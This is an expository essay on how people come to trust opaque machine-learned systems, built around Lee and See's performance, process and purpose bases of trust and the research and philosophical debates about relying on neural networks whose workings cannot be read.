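# Process-based trust in opaque machine-learned systems

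## Performance, process and purpose as grounds for trust

Process-based trust is trust based on how a system works, rather than on how well it has performed or why it was built. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people operate machines. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed research on autopilots, plant controllers and similar equipment, and sorted the information that supports trust into performance, process and purpose. For most of that equipment, information about process was available in principle because an engineer had written down the control procedure.

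An opaque learned system's behaviour comes from parameters, numbers that a training program has fitted to data, and no person wrote a decision procedure for it. Neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, are systems of this kind. A doctor or loan officer deciding how far to rely on one can look at its record and its maker's intentions, but it is much less clear whether they can trust it for how it works.

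### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it.

In 1995, the organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention. Theirs was the most widely used definition when Lee and See wrote. Others have equated trust with the risky act itself. Lee and See prefer to call trust an attitude because they follow the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who held that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Other factors also affect this process, so an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to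 switch it on.

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a doctoral thesis, gives some idea of how large those other influences are. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control manually or through three automatic controllers. A statistical model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much they used the controllers, but it combined their trust with their confidence in their own manual skill and their individual biases. Operators with little trust in the system and a lot of confidence in themselves tended to use manual control. Heavy use of a system is therefore only weak evidence that its users trust it. It also provides no evidence that such trust would be justified.

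### When trust matches the system

Lee and See borrow the terms misuse and disuse for two ways reliance can go wrong. Misuse is unwarranted reliance on automation. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with their new automatic controllers.

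For example, a driver misuses a navigation app if she follows it down a lane she can see is flooded. It is disuse if she ignores the app and sits in a traffic jam that its route avoided.

Calibration is how closely her trust matches what the app can do. Trust that exceeds the app's ability is overtrust, and trust that falls short is distrust. Resolution is how finely her trust distinguishes between levels of ability. Suppose the app picks the best route on 95% of trips along main roads and 55% of trips along farm tracks, and she drives equally often on each. If she expects it to be right 75% of the time on both, her trust matches the app's average but is too low on main roads and too high on farm tracks.

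Specificity is how much a driver's trust in a navigation app varies between the app's functions and over time. With high functional specificity, she may trust the app's routes but doubt the speed limit it displays, because it is good at the first job and poor at the second. With high temporal specificity, her trust drops when the phone loses its satellite signal in a tunnel and recovers at the far end. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", and a driver's trust is appropriate when it does well on all of these measures.

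A record of past trips would eventually correct this driver's average, but it would improve her resolution only if she thought to keep separate scores for main roads and farm tracks. Suppose she learns that the app estimates traffic from other drivers' phones. She can then work out, before any bad trip, that its estimates will be worse on a lane nobody uses. She has learned process information, a fact about how the app produces its output that helps her predict what it will do in cases she has not met.

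### The three bases

The performance basis is what the system does and has done. Lee and See include reliability, predictability and ability under it, and they tie it to particular goals, so a good record at one task is little evidence of how the system will do at another. The process basis is how the system operates and whether that suits the situation. The purpose basis is why the designers developed the system and whether the present use falls within what they intended. A cyclist who follows a navigation app designed for cars is using it outside its purpose, however good its record with cars.

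Lee and See take the terms performance, process and purpose from a 1992 study by Lee and Neville Moray, who had adapted them from research on trust between people. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman reduced the grounds for trusting a person to ability, integrity (keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts) and benevolence (having motives in line with that person's own). Rempel, Holmes and Zanna described trust in close relationships as moving from predictability to dependability and then to faith. In the 1980s, Shoshana Zuboff found a similar progression among workers adapting to computerised plants, who went from trial-and-error experience to an understanding of how the technology operated, and then to a leap of faith.

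| Basis | Question it answers | Mayer, Davis and Schoorman | Rempel, Holmes and Zanna | Zuboff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What does it do? | Ability | Predictability | Trial-and-error experience |
| Process | How does it operate? | Integrity | Dependability | Understanding |
| Purpose | Why did someone develop it? | Benevolence | Faith | Leap of faith |

Trust in machines need not develop in the order of the rows, although some researchers expected it to. When experimenters gave operators a written description of what the automation was for, the operators began with a high level of faith, and trust based on dependability and predictability developed afterwards. Lee and See therefore treat the bases as kinds of information at different levels of abstraction. Which kind a person uses first depends on what the interface, manual and training supply.

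Modest evidence suggests that people distinguish between the three bases. Participants in Lee and Moray's study rated a simulated pasteurisation plant on a separate scale for each. Changes in the plant's performance explained more of the variation in the performance ratings than in the other two, while the presence or absence of a fault had its greatest effect on the process rating. In Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), however, operators' trust still rested mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even if it didn't affect the system's overall performance. This suggests that operators cared about more than results, and they may have taken harmless errors as clues to how the automation worked internally.

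In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) apply the three bases to AI almost unchanged, as ability, process integrity and benevolence of intention. They add a distinction between a model's actual trustworthiness and the cues users judge it by, such as interface features, documentation and explanations. Users often interpret these cues using rules of thumb, so a cue about process can raise trust whether or not the process is trustworthy.

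### Two ideas inside "process"

Lee and See use "process" to cover two different things. They define it as "the degree to which the automation's algorithms are appropriate for the situation" and able to achieve the operator's goals. They also liken it to what the engineer Thomas Sheridan called understandability, and expect operators to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and the algorithms seem capable of the task.

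An algorithm's suitability depends on the algorithm and the situation, regardless of what anyone knows, whereas its understandability depends on who is reading it. An operator may fully understand a crude rule that is wrong for the job and be baffled by one that is right for it. Treating suitability and understandability as the same did little harm for the automation of 2004, because an engineer who could read a control rule could usually also check whether it suited the plant. The way an opaque learned network works may suit the task very well, but nobody can confirm this by reading the network.

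Trust between people complicates the analogy further. Lee and See's review sorts the terms from fourteen earlier works under the three bases, and the terms under process mostly describe character: integrity, consistency, openness, discreetness and sincerity. People infer these qualities from conduct, and Lee and See accept that process trust draws on inferences from performance. Five of the fourteen works have no process entry, only performance and purpose. Trust without a process basis was thus a familiar idea well before neural networks made it a practical problem.

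Lee and See do not make full understanding a condition of trust either. On their account, trust guides reliance where complexity and unforeseen situations make complete understanding impractical. Someone who can work out everything a machine will do has little need for trust. They ask only that people understand the machine well enough to tell where it will do well and where it will not. To that end, they recommend showing operators intermediate results in a form they can follow, and simplifying the algorithms. However, automation that performs efficiently and reliably, which they call trustworthy, sometimes needs algorithms that are extremely hard to understand. Automation that people can trust to the right degree, which they call trustable, may have to be simpler and less capable. They suggest that the simpler system might sometimes be the better choice, and leave the trade-off for others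 to study.

Air traffic controllers came to accept and rely on an automatic short-term conflict alert that they only partly understood. Several European control centres have used the alert since the mid-1990s, despite its known reliability problems. Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003), in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, conclude that controllers will trust automation as long as they understand its limitations and can clearly see its benefits. This is an interpretation of survey results and operating experience, not an experimental finding. The controllers may also have learned the alert's limits from its false and needless warnings, in which case their knowledge would concern its performance. Still, they needed to know where the tool went wrong and could rely on it without knowing its code.

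### Written rules and fitted parameters

A household thermostat is an example of a readable process. Its rule might be to switch the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. Anyone who knows this rule can predict what the thermostat will do on a night colder than any in its record. They can also foresee that it will fail to keep the house warm if sunlight heats the sensor.

An autopilot is far more complicated, but it is basically the same sort of thing. A simple one holds an altitude by measuring the gap between the aircraft's height and the height the pilot has chosen, then moving the control surfaces according to the size of the gap and how fast it is changing. A modern autopilot has many modes, and pilots sometimes get confused about which one is active. But engineers wrote a control law for each mode, and other engineers can read it and compare it with the conditions of a flight.

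The basic step in a neural network is simple. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A layer of a thousand units that each take a thousand inputs has a million weights, and large language models have many billions. Training typically starts from random weights and adjusts them a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the error on a set of examples.

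People write the program that trains a loan-approval network, but nobody writes the rule that leads from an applicant's details to a refusal. Anyone who has the finished file can print every weight, but no single weight amounts to "refuse if income is below 20,000". Whatever rule the network follows exists only as the joint effect of the weights, and one generally has to run the network to find out what that rule implies for a new applicant.

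### Kinds of opacity

Systems can be opaque for different reasons, which call for different remedies. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three in a 2016 paper on machine-learning algorithms. First, a company may keep its system secret to protect its business or to stop others from gaming it. Disclosure by contract, by law or by choice removes this kind of opacity. Second, the code may be open to readers who lack the skill to follow it. Training or a hired expert will help them. The third kind comes from the scale of machine learning and the way it works. It remains even when a skilled reader has full access to the system, and once the weights are published, the owner can interpret them no better than the public can.

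In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2008) had already defined this last kind, with computer simulations in mind. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that matter to justifying the result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible ever to know them all. He argues that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

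The evidence does not fully support the argument, because the definition requires impossibility and the evidence concerns what people can manage in practice. The definition also leaves open which elements are relevant. Humphreys allows that a step in a mathematical proof may matter to one reader and be trivial to another, and he notes an old dispute about whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output to believe the display. Similarly, for a person deciding whether to rely on a network, the relevant elements might be every multiplication or a few facts about what the network responds to. If a few facts are enough, a system can be opaque in Humphreys's sense and still yield useful process information.

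A trained network is also harder to understand than most of the simulations Humphreys had in mind. A physicist can read and criticise the equations behind a weather simulation, even if nobody can follow the billions of steps from those equations to the forecast. A network's steps are just as hard to follow, and it has no comparable equations that a person could read.

Four kinds of evidence might fill part of that gap. An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output, often a list of the input features that mattered most. A reasoning trace is text that a language model writes before its answer and that resembles step-by-step working. Interpretability tools read or change a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, to learn how the network works. In an expert audit, specialists examine the system, and other people trust it on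 the specialists' word.

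## What the framework predicts when the process cannot be read

Lee and See wrote about machines whose control procedures engineers could read, so they do not discuss what happens to trust when nobody can. But their account of how performance, process and purpose support one another has implications for a system whose process is unreadable. The table separates their claims from conclusions that require further inference.

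| Prediction for an opaque system | Lee and See's claim | Further inference |
|---|---|---|
| Trust is volatile | Trust that depends on a single basis can be volatile or fragile | Without process information, users often have little except the record |
| A good record is weak evidence of purpose | People infer process from performance, and purpose from process | Nobody can examine the mechanism that connects the two |
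| Trust is less specific to function and moment | Appropriate trust requires understanding how context affects capability | Users cannot foresee which contexts matter |
| People lean on category, reputation, manner and feeling | Trust forms by analytic, analogical and affective routes | The analytic route has less to work with |
| False process information can pass unnoticed | Trust suffers when the bases conflict with each other or with observation | A false account that avoids both conflicts causes no alarm |

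### Trust that depends on the record alone

The claim about volatility comes from research on people. Lee and See cite McKnight and colleagues, who found that trust can be stable when it draws on several factors and fragile when it draws on one. They also cite Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, who argue that trust based on understanding a partner's motives is less fragile than trust based only on the partner's reliability. Lee and See themselves extend the idea to machines.

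A formal model helps to show why it might hold there. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, represent a person's view of a machine as a set of possible accounts of how it works, each with a probability. The person's confidence that the machine will do its job is then

P(success) = Σ P(success | M) × P(M)

where M stands for each account in turn. When the person sees the machine succeed or fail, the probabilities of the accounts change by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

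Suppose a network that reads scans has learned either a sound method, which is right on 98% of scans, or a shaky one, which is right on 60%. A doctor thinks it 80% likely that the method is sound, so she is about 90% confident in the network's next reading. Then she sees one error. The shaky method is twenty times as likely to produce an error, so the probability that the method is sound falls to 17%, and her confidence in the next reading falls to 66%. If she had known that the error came from a scanner fault that would have caused an error with either method, she would have had no reason to change her view of the network. When she doesn't know why an error happened, a steep loss of trust can be reasonable.

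Operators in the studies that Lee and See review behave roughly as the framework predicts. When a fault persists, their trust declines until they understand the fault and learn to work around it. They will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. A small fault with unpredictable results hurts their trust more than a large, constant one.

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues tested how an explanation affects trust. Students used an automated aid to search slides of terrain for a camouflaged soldier. They initially considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the experimenters had told them why the aid might err.

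In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report five studies in which participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had seen the model forecast were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They also lost confidence faster in the model than in a person who made the same mistake. Their trust in the model was volatile, but missing process information cannot fully explain this, because participants could not see how the human forecaster reasoned either.

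Their beliefs about machines in general may explain the difference. Alarcon and Capiola (2025), in *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, describe an all-or-none belief that people should abandon a machine once it errs. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) report in their review, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, that trust declines quickly after errors, especially on tasks people consider easy. A user may reason that a system that fails at an easy task must be worse at every harder one. That inference is often sensible with people, but the tasks they find easy may not be easy for a learned system.

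Trust can also swing for reasons unrelated to process information. An operator who stops using an automatic controller no longer sees how well it performs, so her trust has little chance to recover. Lee and See suggest that a small difference in initial trust may therefore lead one operator to fully automatic control and another to fully manual.

### From the record to the purpose

On Lee and See's account, people reason from performance to process and from process to purpose. They also reason in reverse, from the designers' aim to a likely mechanism and from the mechanism to likely performance. For example, tenants may notice that an idle lift always returns to the ground floor. An engineer who reads the controller finds the rule, with a note that it shortens waits during the morning rush. She can predict that the lift will be badly placed in the evening, when people are leaving from the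 upper floors.

A controller trained on data might send the lift to the ground floor too. It might do so because training rewarded short waits or low energy use, or because most of the recorded journeys were in the morning. The tenants can still guess at a purpose from what the lift does, but several purposes fit the same behaviour, and the engineer has no rule to read that would show which is right.

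Purpose is a difficult basis for trusting any machine. Lee and See point out that automation has no intentions of its own and embodies those of its designers. In conventional automation, an engineer turns an intention into a written specification and then into a control rule, and a colleague can check the rule against the specification. The designers of a learned system choose training data and an objective, a numerical score that the training program tries to improve. Their intentions affect the system's behaviour only through that training. For example, a bank may want a network that predicts which applicants will repay. If its data cover only people its loan officers chose to lend to, the network learns who repays among those people and may be wrong about everyone else.

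Frame, Coulthard and colleagues argue in *Whether to trust* (2024) that people have less control over such systems because nobody directly determines how the model reaches its conclusions. This lack of control could add to users' doubts about whether the system serves their goals if its makers do not communicate their intent. In a three-month pilot of a sleep-advice system, ten adults chose the objective themselves, either more total sleep or more slow-wave sleep, so they knew more about their system's purpose than most users do. The researchers also told them that the models predicted total sleep time with 89% accuracy on average. Participants still could not tell from the objective or the accuracy figure whether a particular recommendation reflected a real cause of better sleep or a coincidence in a few months of data.

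In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude language models that explains how the company wants them to behave and why. The company uses the document in training, so it is better evidence than an advertisement, and testers can compare the models' behaviour with it. But it is weaker evidence of what a model will do than a design specification is for an autopilot. An inspector can check each clause of the specification against the control law that implements it, whereas nobody can find the part of a network that implements a clause of the constitution simply by reading the weights. People usually check the model by testing its behaviour, which supplies more evidence about performance.

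### Knowing when the system will fail

Lee and See cite a study in which air traffic controllers' trust in decision aids became more appropriate after training on how the aids' reliability varied with the situation. If users of an opaque system cannot tell which situations are difficult for it, they will probably trust it about equally in all of them.

The pasteurisation-plant experiments count against the simplest version of this prediction. A fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. The operators could tell the controllers apart by their performance alone. However, the plant had only a few controllers with separate functions, while a language model handles thousands of tasks through the same text box.

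*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people generalise in that harder case. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

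For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates, so they were not treating one success as a sign of general ability. When they did revise, their changes were consistent enough for a text-classification program to predict. Vafa and his co-authors compare this to judging another person's expertise. Someone who can do college physics can presumably do elementary maths, but may know nothing about Japanese literature.

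Such inferences go wrong when a model's abilities are not arranged like a person's. The researchers measure a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

where h(x | f) is the share of the work that a person gives to model f in the form of question x, and t is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An ordinary benchmark fixes the mix of questions in advance. Here the mix depends on what people believe about the model.

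Vafa and colleagues compare a model that can do only arithmetic with one that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. Suppose people use the first only for arithmetic, but assume from the second's successes that it can do all mathematics. If they give the second model equal amounts of the three subjects, it gets 67% right, while the first gets 100%. Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models where one is at least as good on every question and neither is always right or always wrong.

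They also found something similar in real models. Where mistakes had minor consequences, larger models matched people's expectations better. Where mistakes had serious consequences, the largest models did worse, because people drew overconfident conclusions from short interactions. GPT-4 was among the more capable models compared, and current models fail on different questions. The survey was also artificial, since participants saw a single answer from an unnamed model. Still, the results suggest a correction to the prediction. People's trust in an opaque system can remain specific to particular functions, but they may distinguish between those functions in ways that would suit a human expert.

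There are possible remedies other than process information. Meyers, Murry and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, asked 130 people to check a network's labels on pictures of cats and dogs. In each of ten rounds, they had 15 seconds to review 15 pictures, about three of them mislabeled. A green border meant the network's stated confidence was at least 80%, and a yellow border meant it was lower. Half of the design used a network whose confidence roughly tracked its accuracy, and the other half a conventional network that was confident even when it was wrong.

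In written comments, people who used the better-calibrated network said more than four times as often that it was accurate when confident. One participant estimated that green labels were right about 95% of the time and yellow ones wrong about 95% of the time. The study counted themes in the comments without testing them statistically, but the comments show how users can learn when to doubt a network without learning how it works. The borders would help less with unusual pictures, because the network's confidence might be wrong on those.

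### Category, reputation, manner and feeling

Lee and See distinguish three routes by which people turn information into trust. On the analytic route, a person uses a mental model of how the system works to weigh evidence about what the agent can do and what might stop it. On the analogical route, which takes less effort, the person puts the agent into a familiar category, or accepts what others report about it, and trusts it accordingly. On the affective route, the person responds emotionally when the agent meets or violates their expectations, and that emotion guides their attention and choices.

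These routes operate together even for machines that anyone could understand. Lee and See think that feelings influence analysis more than analysis influences feelings, and they note that expert decision-makers rarely calculate consciously. Opacity might increase the influence of feelings further, because a user with no mental model of the system has less to analyse.

Older studies suggest how strong the other influences can be. People respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect. In a survey of more than 1,400 people, the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as speed of response, a listed physical address and photographs of the organisation. Lee and See warn that trust by category can collapse in abnormal situations, when the usual assurances no longer apply.

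Feelings can also carry information about a process. Zuboff interviewed an operator who used to judge a boiler by its noise and the colour of the fire, and who felt uneasy when computerisation took him away from both. His unease was sensible because combustion itself produced the noise and colour. A chatbot's fluency and confidence are much more loosely connected to whether it has a sound way of answering the question.

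Recent work finds similar tendencies with AI. Alarcon and Capiola expect that people's general tendency to trust machines matters most when they know little about a particular system. Everett and colleagues conclude that people form impressions of an AI system's competence and morality from limited cues, much as they do with other people. They cite a study in which participants found it natural to say they trusted an AI, but not to say they trusted the moon or the number five.

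This evidence shows that people use such cues, but not that they use them more when a system is opaque. To test that, researchers could give two groups the same system, explain how it works to only one group, and vary its reputation or manner in both. If the prediction is right, reputation and manner should affect the uninformed group more.

### Accounts that fit together but do not fit the system

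Lee and See describe two ways information about an agent can undermine trust. Coherence is poor when the bases of trust conflict with one another, as when a manager's actions contradict his announced intentions. Correspondence is poor when what people infer conflicts with what they observe. A false account of a system's process may therefore go unnoticed if it agrees with both the system's stated purpose and its record so far.

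Suppose a bank tells its staff that its lending network weighs income and past repayments. The explanation fits the bank's purpose, and the network's decisions look reasonable. But the network depends on applicants' postcodes, which happen to track income in that city. The staff will see nothing that contradicts the explanation until the bank expands to a city where rich and poor people share postcodes. Until then, their false belief makes them unjustifiably confident about the new cases that information about the process should help them judge.

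The camouflaged-soldier experiments support part of this. Knowing why the aid might err led the students to trust and rely on it more, even when this was unwarranted. The evidence is indirect, because the experimenters did not compare true explanations with false ones.

Weaker evidence comes from a replication of the pasteurisation experiments, the first study in Jieun Lee's doctoral thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Lee varied the errors in a pump and in the display that reported its flow rate. On a 100-point scale, operators' trust averaged 83 with an accurate display, 79 with one that always read 10% too high, and 75 with one that erred at random. Only the difference between the accurate and the random display was statistically significant. Consistent errors may therefore damage trust less than random ones, but the analysis included only nine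 people and could easily have missed a real effect. The result also concerns false information about what the pump was doing, not about how it worked.

People may even prefer a false account if it describes a familiar method. Zahedi and colleagues treat process information as how closely the machine's plan matches the one the person considers best. Frame and colleagues similarly argue that an explanation gives people their own grounds for trust only if it fits their existing mental model. By these standards, a true description of a superior but unfamiliar method would do worse than a false description of a familiar one.

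Frame and colleagues argue that when a model outperforms experts, its reasoning must differ from theirs, so even experts can trust it only on outside assurance. This is too strong, because a network might beat radiologists by looking for the same signs they do and never getting tired. The argument works better for a network that has found a sign radiologists do not know about. Radiologists would then have to judge whether an unfamiliar method suits the task.

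### Whether people judge process separately

The predictions assume that process affects trust independently of performance. If people rate a system's process highly whenever it performs well, removing process information should have little effect on their trust.

Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* found that faith came before dependability and predictability, which seemed to show that different bases of trust matter at different times. If that order held generally, new users of opaque systems would first base their trust on purpose and might not miss process information at first.

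Jieun Lee's replication did not find that order. She recruited twelve students and excluded three who let the plant's main vat run empty. The table gives R², the proportion of the variation in overall trust that each rating accounted for on its own.

| Stage | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of the automatic pump | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| First training session | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
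| Last training session | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Main experiment, plant without errors | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Dependability was the best predictor at every stage. Long, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, took this failure to replicate as a reason to repeat the experiment. Nine people are too few to settle whether trust in a new machine starts with faith, but the evidence is now mixed.

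The questionnaire does not support reading the table as evidence that process dominates trust, even though researchers often equate dependability with the process basis. The dependability question was how far operators could count on the pump to do its job, and the overall question was how far they trusted the pump. These are nearly the same question, which would explain the high figures. None of the questions about the three bases covered how the pump worked.

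The faith question may have come closer to measuring process-based trust. It asked whether the pump would cope with other states of the system in the future, and someone who understands a mechanism is in a good position to answer that. In a later study with engineering students, Jieun Lee found that dependability was again the best predictor at most stages, but faith was the best predictor when participants understood the mechanisms of all the subsystems. They may have been using process information to judge cases they had not seen, which the questionnaire recorded as faith.

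Studies of image classifiers provide better evidence that people judge process separately. In earlier experiments that Meyers and colleagues summarise, people who worked with a well-calibrated classifier rated its performance and purpose more highly than people who worked with a poorly calibrated one. The two groups' process ratings differed only in a task where people could see that the classifier had low confidence because the picture was always outside the categories it could recognise. If process ratings simply followed performance ratings, they should have differed in the other tasks too.

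Many trust questionnaires cannot detect such a difference. Everett and colleagues report that researchers do not consistently separate performance from process and purpose. They describe one recent model that divides trust in AI into performance trust and moral trust, where moral trust covers whether a system seems ethical and sincere. This model has no clear place for a doctor who thinks a network has a good record and honest makers but does not know whether its method suits her patients.

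It therefore remains unclear how much process ratings add once performance is known. A direct test would record people's performance ratings first, then check whether their process ratings improve predictions of when they rely on the system. Zahedi and colleagues showed that changing people's beliefs about an agent changes their trust, and they measured perceptions of performance, process and purpose separately. However, their framework describes agents that plan with an explicit model of their task, which a neural network does not provide. Even a reliable process rating would measure only people's beliefs about the mechanism, so the bank's staff might rate the lending network's process highly while being wrong about what it does.

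## Deciding whether a use needs process information at all

Some uses of an opaque system do not need process information. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. Lithium has stabilised patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors accepted both drugs because of their results, and good results might be enough to justify using a neural network too.

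### The case for a good record

The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medical AI in 2019, and *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) builds on it. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers understand what holds a bridge up well enough to explain each choice in its design, whereas doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why. Medical theories have also misled people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they reasoned that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

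A doctor's judgement is opaque too, since she often cannot say exactly which features of a patient led to it. London argues that choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one harms patients. Suppose an opaque network misses 5% of cancers and an explainable model misses 8%. Among 10,000 people with cancer, choosing the explainable model would leave another 300 undiagnosed.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin recommends avoiding opaque models for such decisions and using models that people can understand from the start. Babic and colleagues also favour understandable models where developers can build them, but they point out that this is difficult for images and text, and that an equally accurate simple model may not exist.

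London expects a lot of a system's record. He wants regulators to restrict each system to specific tasks on which researchers have validated its accuracy, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants researchers to test it on several data sets, compare it with standard care in trials on new patients, and recheck its accuracy as clinical practice changes. A network that reads one kind of scan could meet these conditions, but a general-purpose chatbot has no comparable list of approved uses.

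### Reliable methods that nobody can follow

Reliabilism, a theory in the philosophy of knowledge, is a more general form of the argument. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands that process. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply the theory to computer simulations. They accept Humphreys's point that nobody can follow every step of a simulation, but argue that researchers can still be justified in believing its results if it is reliable.

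Unlike traditional reliabilism, Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism requires researchers to have some way to tell which simulations are reliable. They need not check every step of a computation, but they must have reasons to trust the methods used to establish its reliability. Durán and Formanek describe four sources of reliability, which apply only partly to neural networks.

| Source | For a simulation | For a neural network |
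|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Check that the code solves the model's equations, then compare the results with measurements | Researchers can compare answers with known cases, but have no equations for the task to check the weights against |
| Robustness analysis | See whether different models give the same result, then find the structure they share | Researchers can compare networks' answers, but cannot easily find a shared structure |
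| History of successes and failures | Learn from earlier uses of the same techniques | The history may be short, or concern older networks |
| Expert knowledge | Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether results are plausible | Experts can judge the results, but nobody chose the network's rule |

For example, Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One followed individuals through a realistic network of contacts, and the other moved groups of people between regions. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second predicted a 5–10% larger epidemic. The researchers could explain the difference because they knew the second simulation left out the detailed pattern of contacts. Researchers comparing two neural networks have no such list of assumptions to explain a disagreement, and the networks may agree only because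 both learned the same mistake from the same data.

Computational reliabilism therefore requires more than a good track record. Durán and Formanek count verification among the stronger sources of reliability, but verification uses process information that an opaque learned system mostly lacks. The case for trusting a neural network therefore has to rest mostly on validation. Durán has since extended the account to algorithms in general, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) applies it to medical AI. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot measure how much reliability each source provides, or say where the chain of methods used to justify other methods ends.

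Critics of relying on reliability alone point to what happens outside the validation data. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI is a problem insofar as it undermines a model's ability to work in new settings and the quality of the decisions clinicians make with it. An accuracy figure for the model alone does not establish either, and the quality of decisions also depends on the doctor, who has to decide when to overrule the model.

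### Running a system instead of reading it

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, goes further than London. Shen argues that understanding a model's inner workings is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it, while being able to run it at will is both. The argument starts from the idea that people trust a model to do something in particular. Shen calls this a contract, which specifies the tasks, the kind of data and the standard for success. A model's trustworthiness is then

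P(the model meets the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

Someone who can run the model on any data can gather this evidence without looking inside, but someone who can only read the model may not be able to. Programmers can trust a short program after reading it, but they test a long one, and some programs behave in ways that nobody can determine without running them.

Shen says that the first half of this argument follows from the definitions, but concedes that putting it into practice may take enormous effort. A network that classifies black-and-white pictures of just 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Testing them all at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years, so testers have to choose a sample, and they can use process information to decide where to look. In one of Shen's examples, an analysis shows that an image classifier uses spoons to recognise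 chocolate sauce. A tester can then immediately try sauce without spoons and spoons without sauce. Shen accepts that such findings can greatly reduce the data needed, and that they help when people cannot fully specify the contract.

Shen also points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that heart patients check their pulse after receiving a pacemaker but gradually stop. These users manage without process information, but the examples do not show that everyone can, because engineers designed both devices and can read the designs.

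### Decisions that need a justification

People often ask how a system works because they want to know whether its decision was right or fair. Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, summarises the philosopher Maya Krishnan's argument that these are different questions. If you ask someone why she gave an answer, an account of her neurons firing will not help, and a causal account of a neural network may be no better as a justification. Krishnan also argues that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as fairness, which they may be able to reach in other ways.

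Babic and colleagues develop a similar view by distinguishing motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An appeal judge normally reviews whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover what really moved her. Likewise, a patient placed low in the queue for a kidney is owed a justification for his position, which might cite his medical need, his chance of surviving the operation and society's rules about fair treatment. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

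One of their own examples suggests a limit to this. They imagine a transparent and otherwise fair queueing algorithm that reduces a patient's chance of fair treatment by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use it to show, correctly, that understanding an algorithm does not guarantee trust in it. But the example also shows why someone might want to read the algorithm, since anyone who reads the rule will see the penalty at once. If one patient in 200 drives such a car, a review of 1,000 decisions will include about five such patients, far too few to reveal the penalty.

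Some justifications also depend on facts about the process. Babic and colleagues allow that society may want to keep race out of the calculation whatever the consequences. Balanced outcomes cannot show that a system ignores race, because it might use race in ways that cancel out. Their discussion of a flu outbreak raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a policy of treating the sickest first refuses Black patients four times as often as White patients. The policy might still be defensible if the White patients are sicker, but it would be much harder to defend if the system is missing illness in Black patients. To choose between these explanations, someone has to find out why the patients were refused.

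### Outputs that people can check

A person who can check an answer doesn't need an explanation of how the system found it or a record of how often the system has failed. If a language model gives two factors of a 300-digit number, for example, anyone with a computer can multiply them and see whether they are right.

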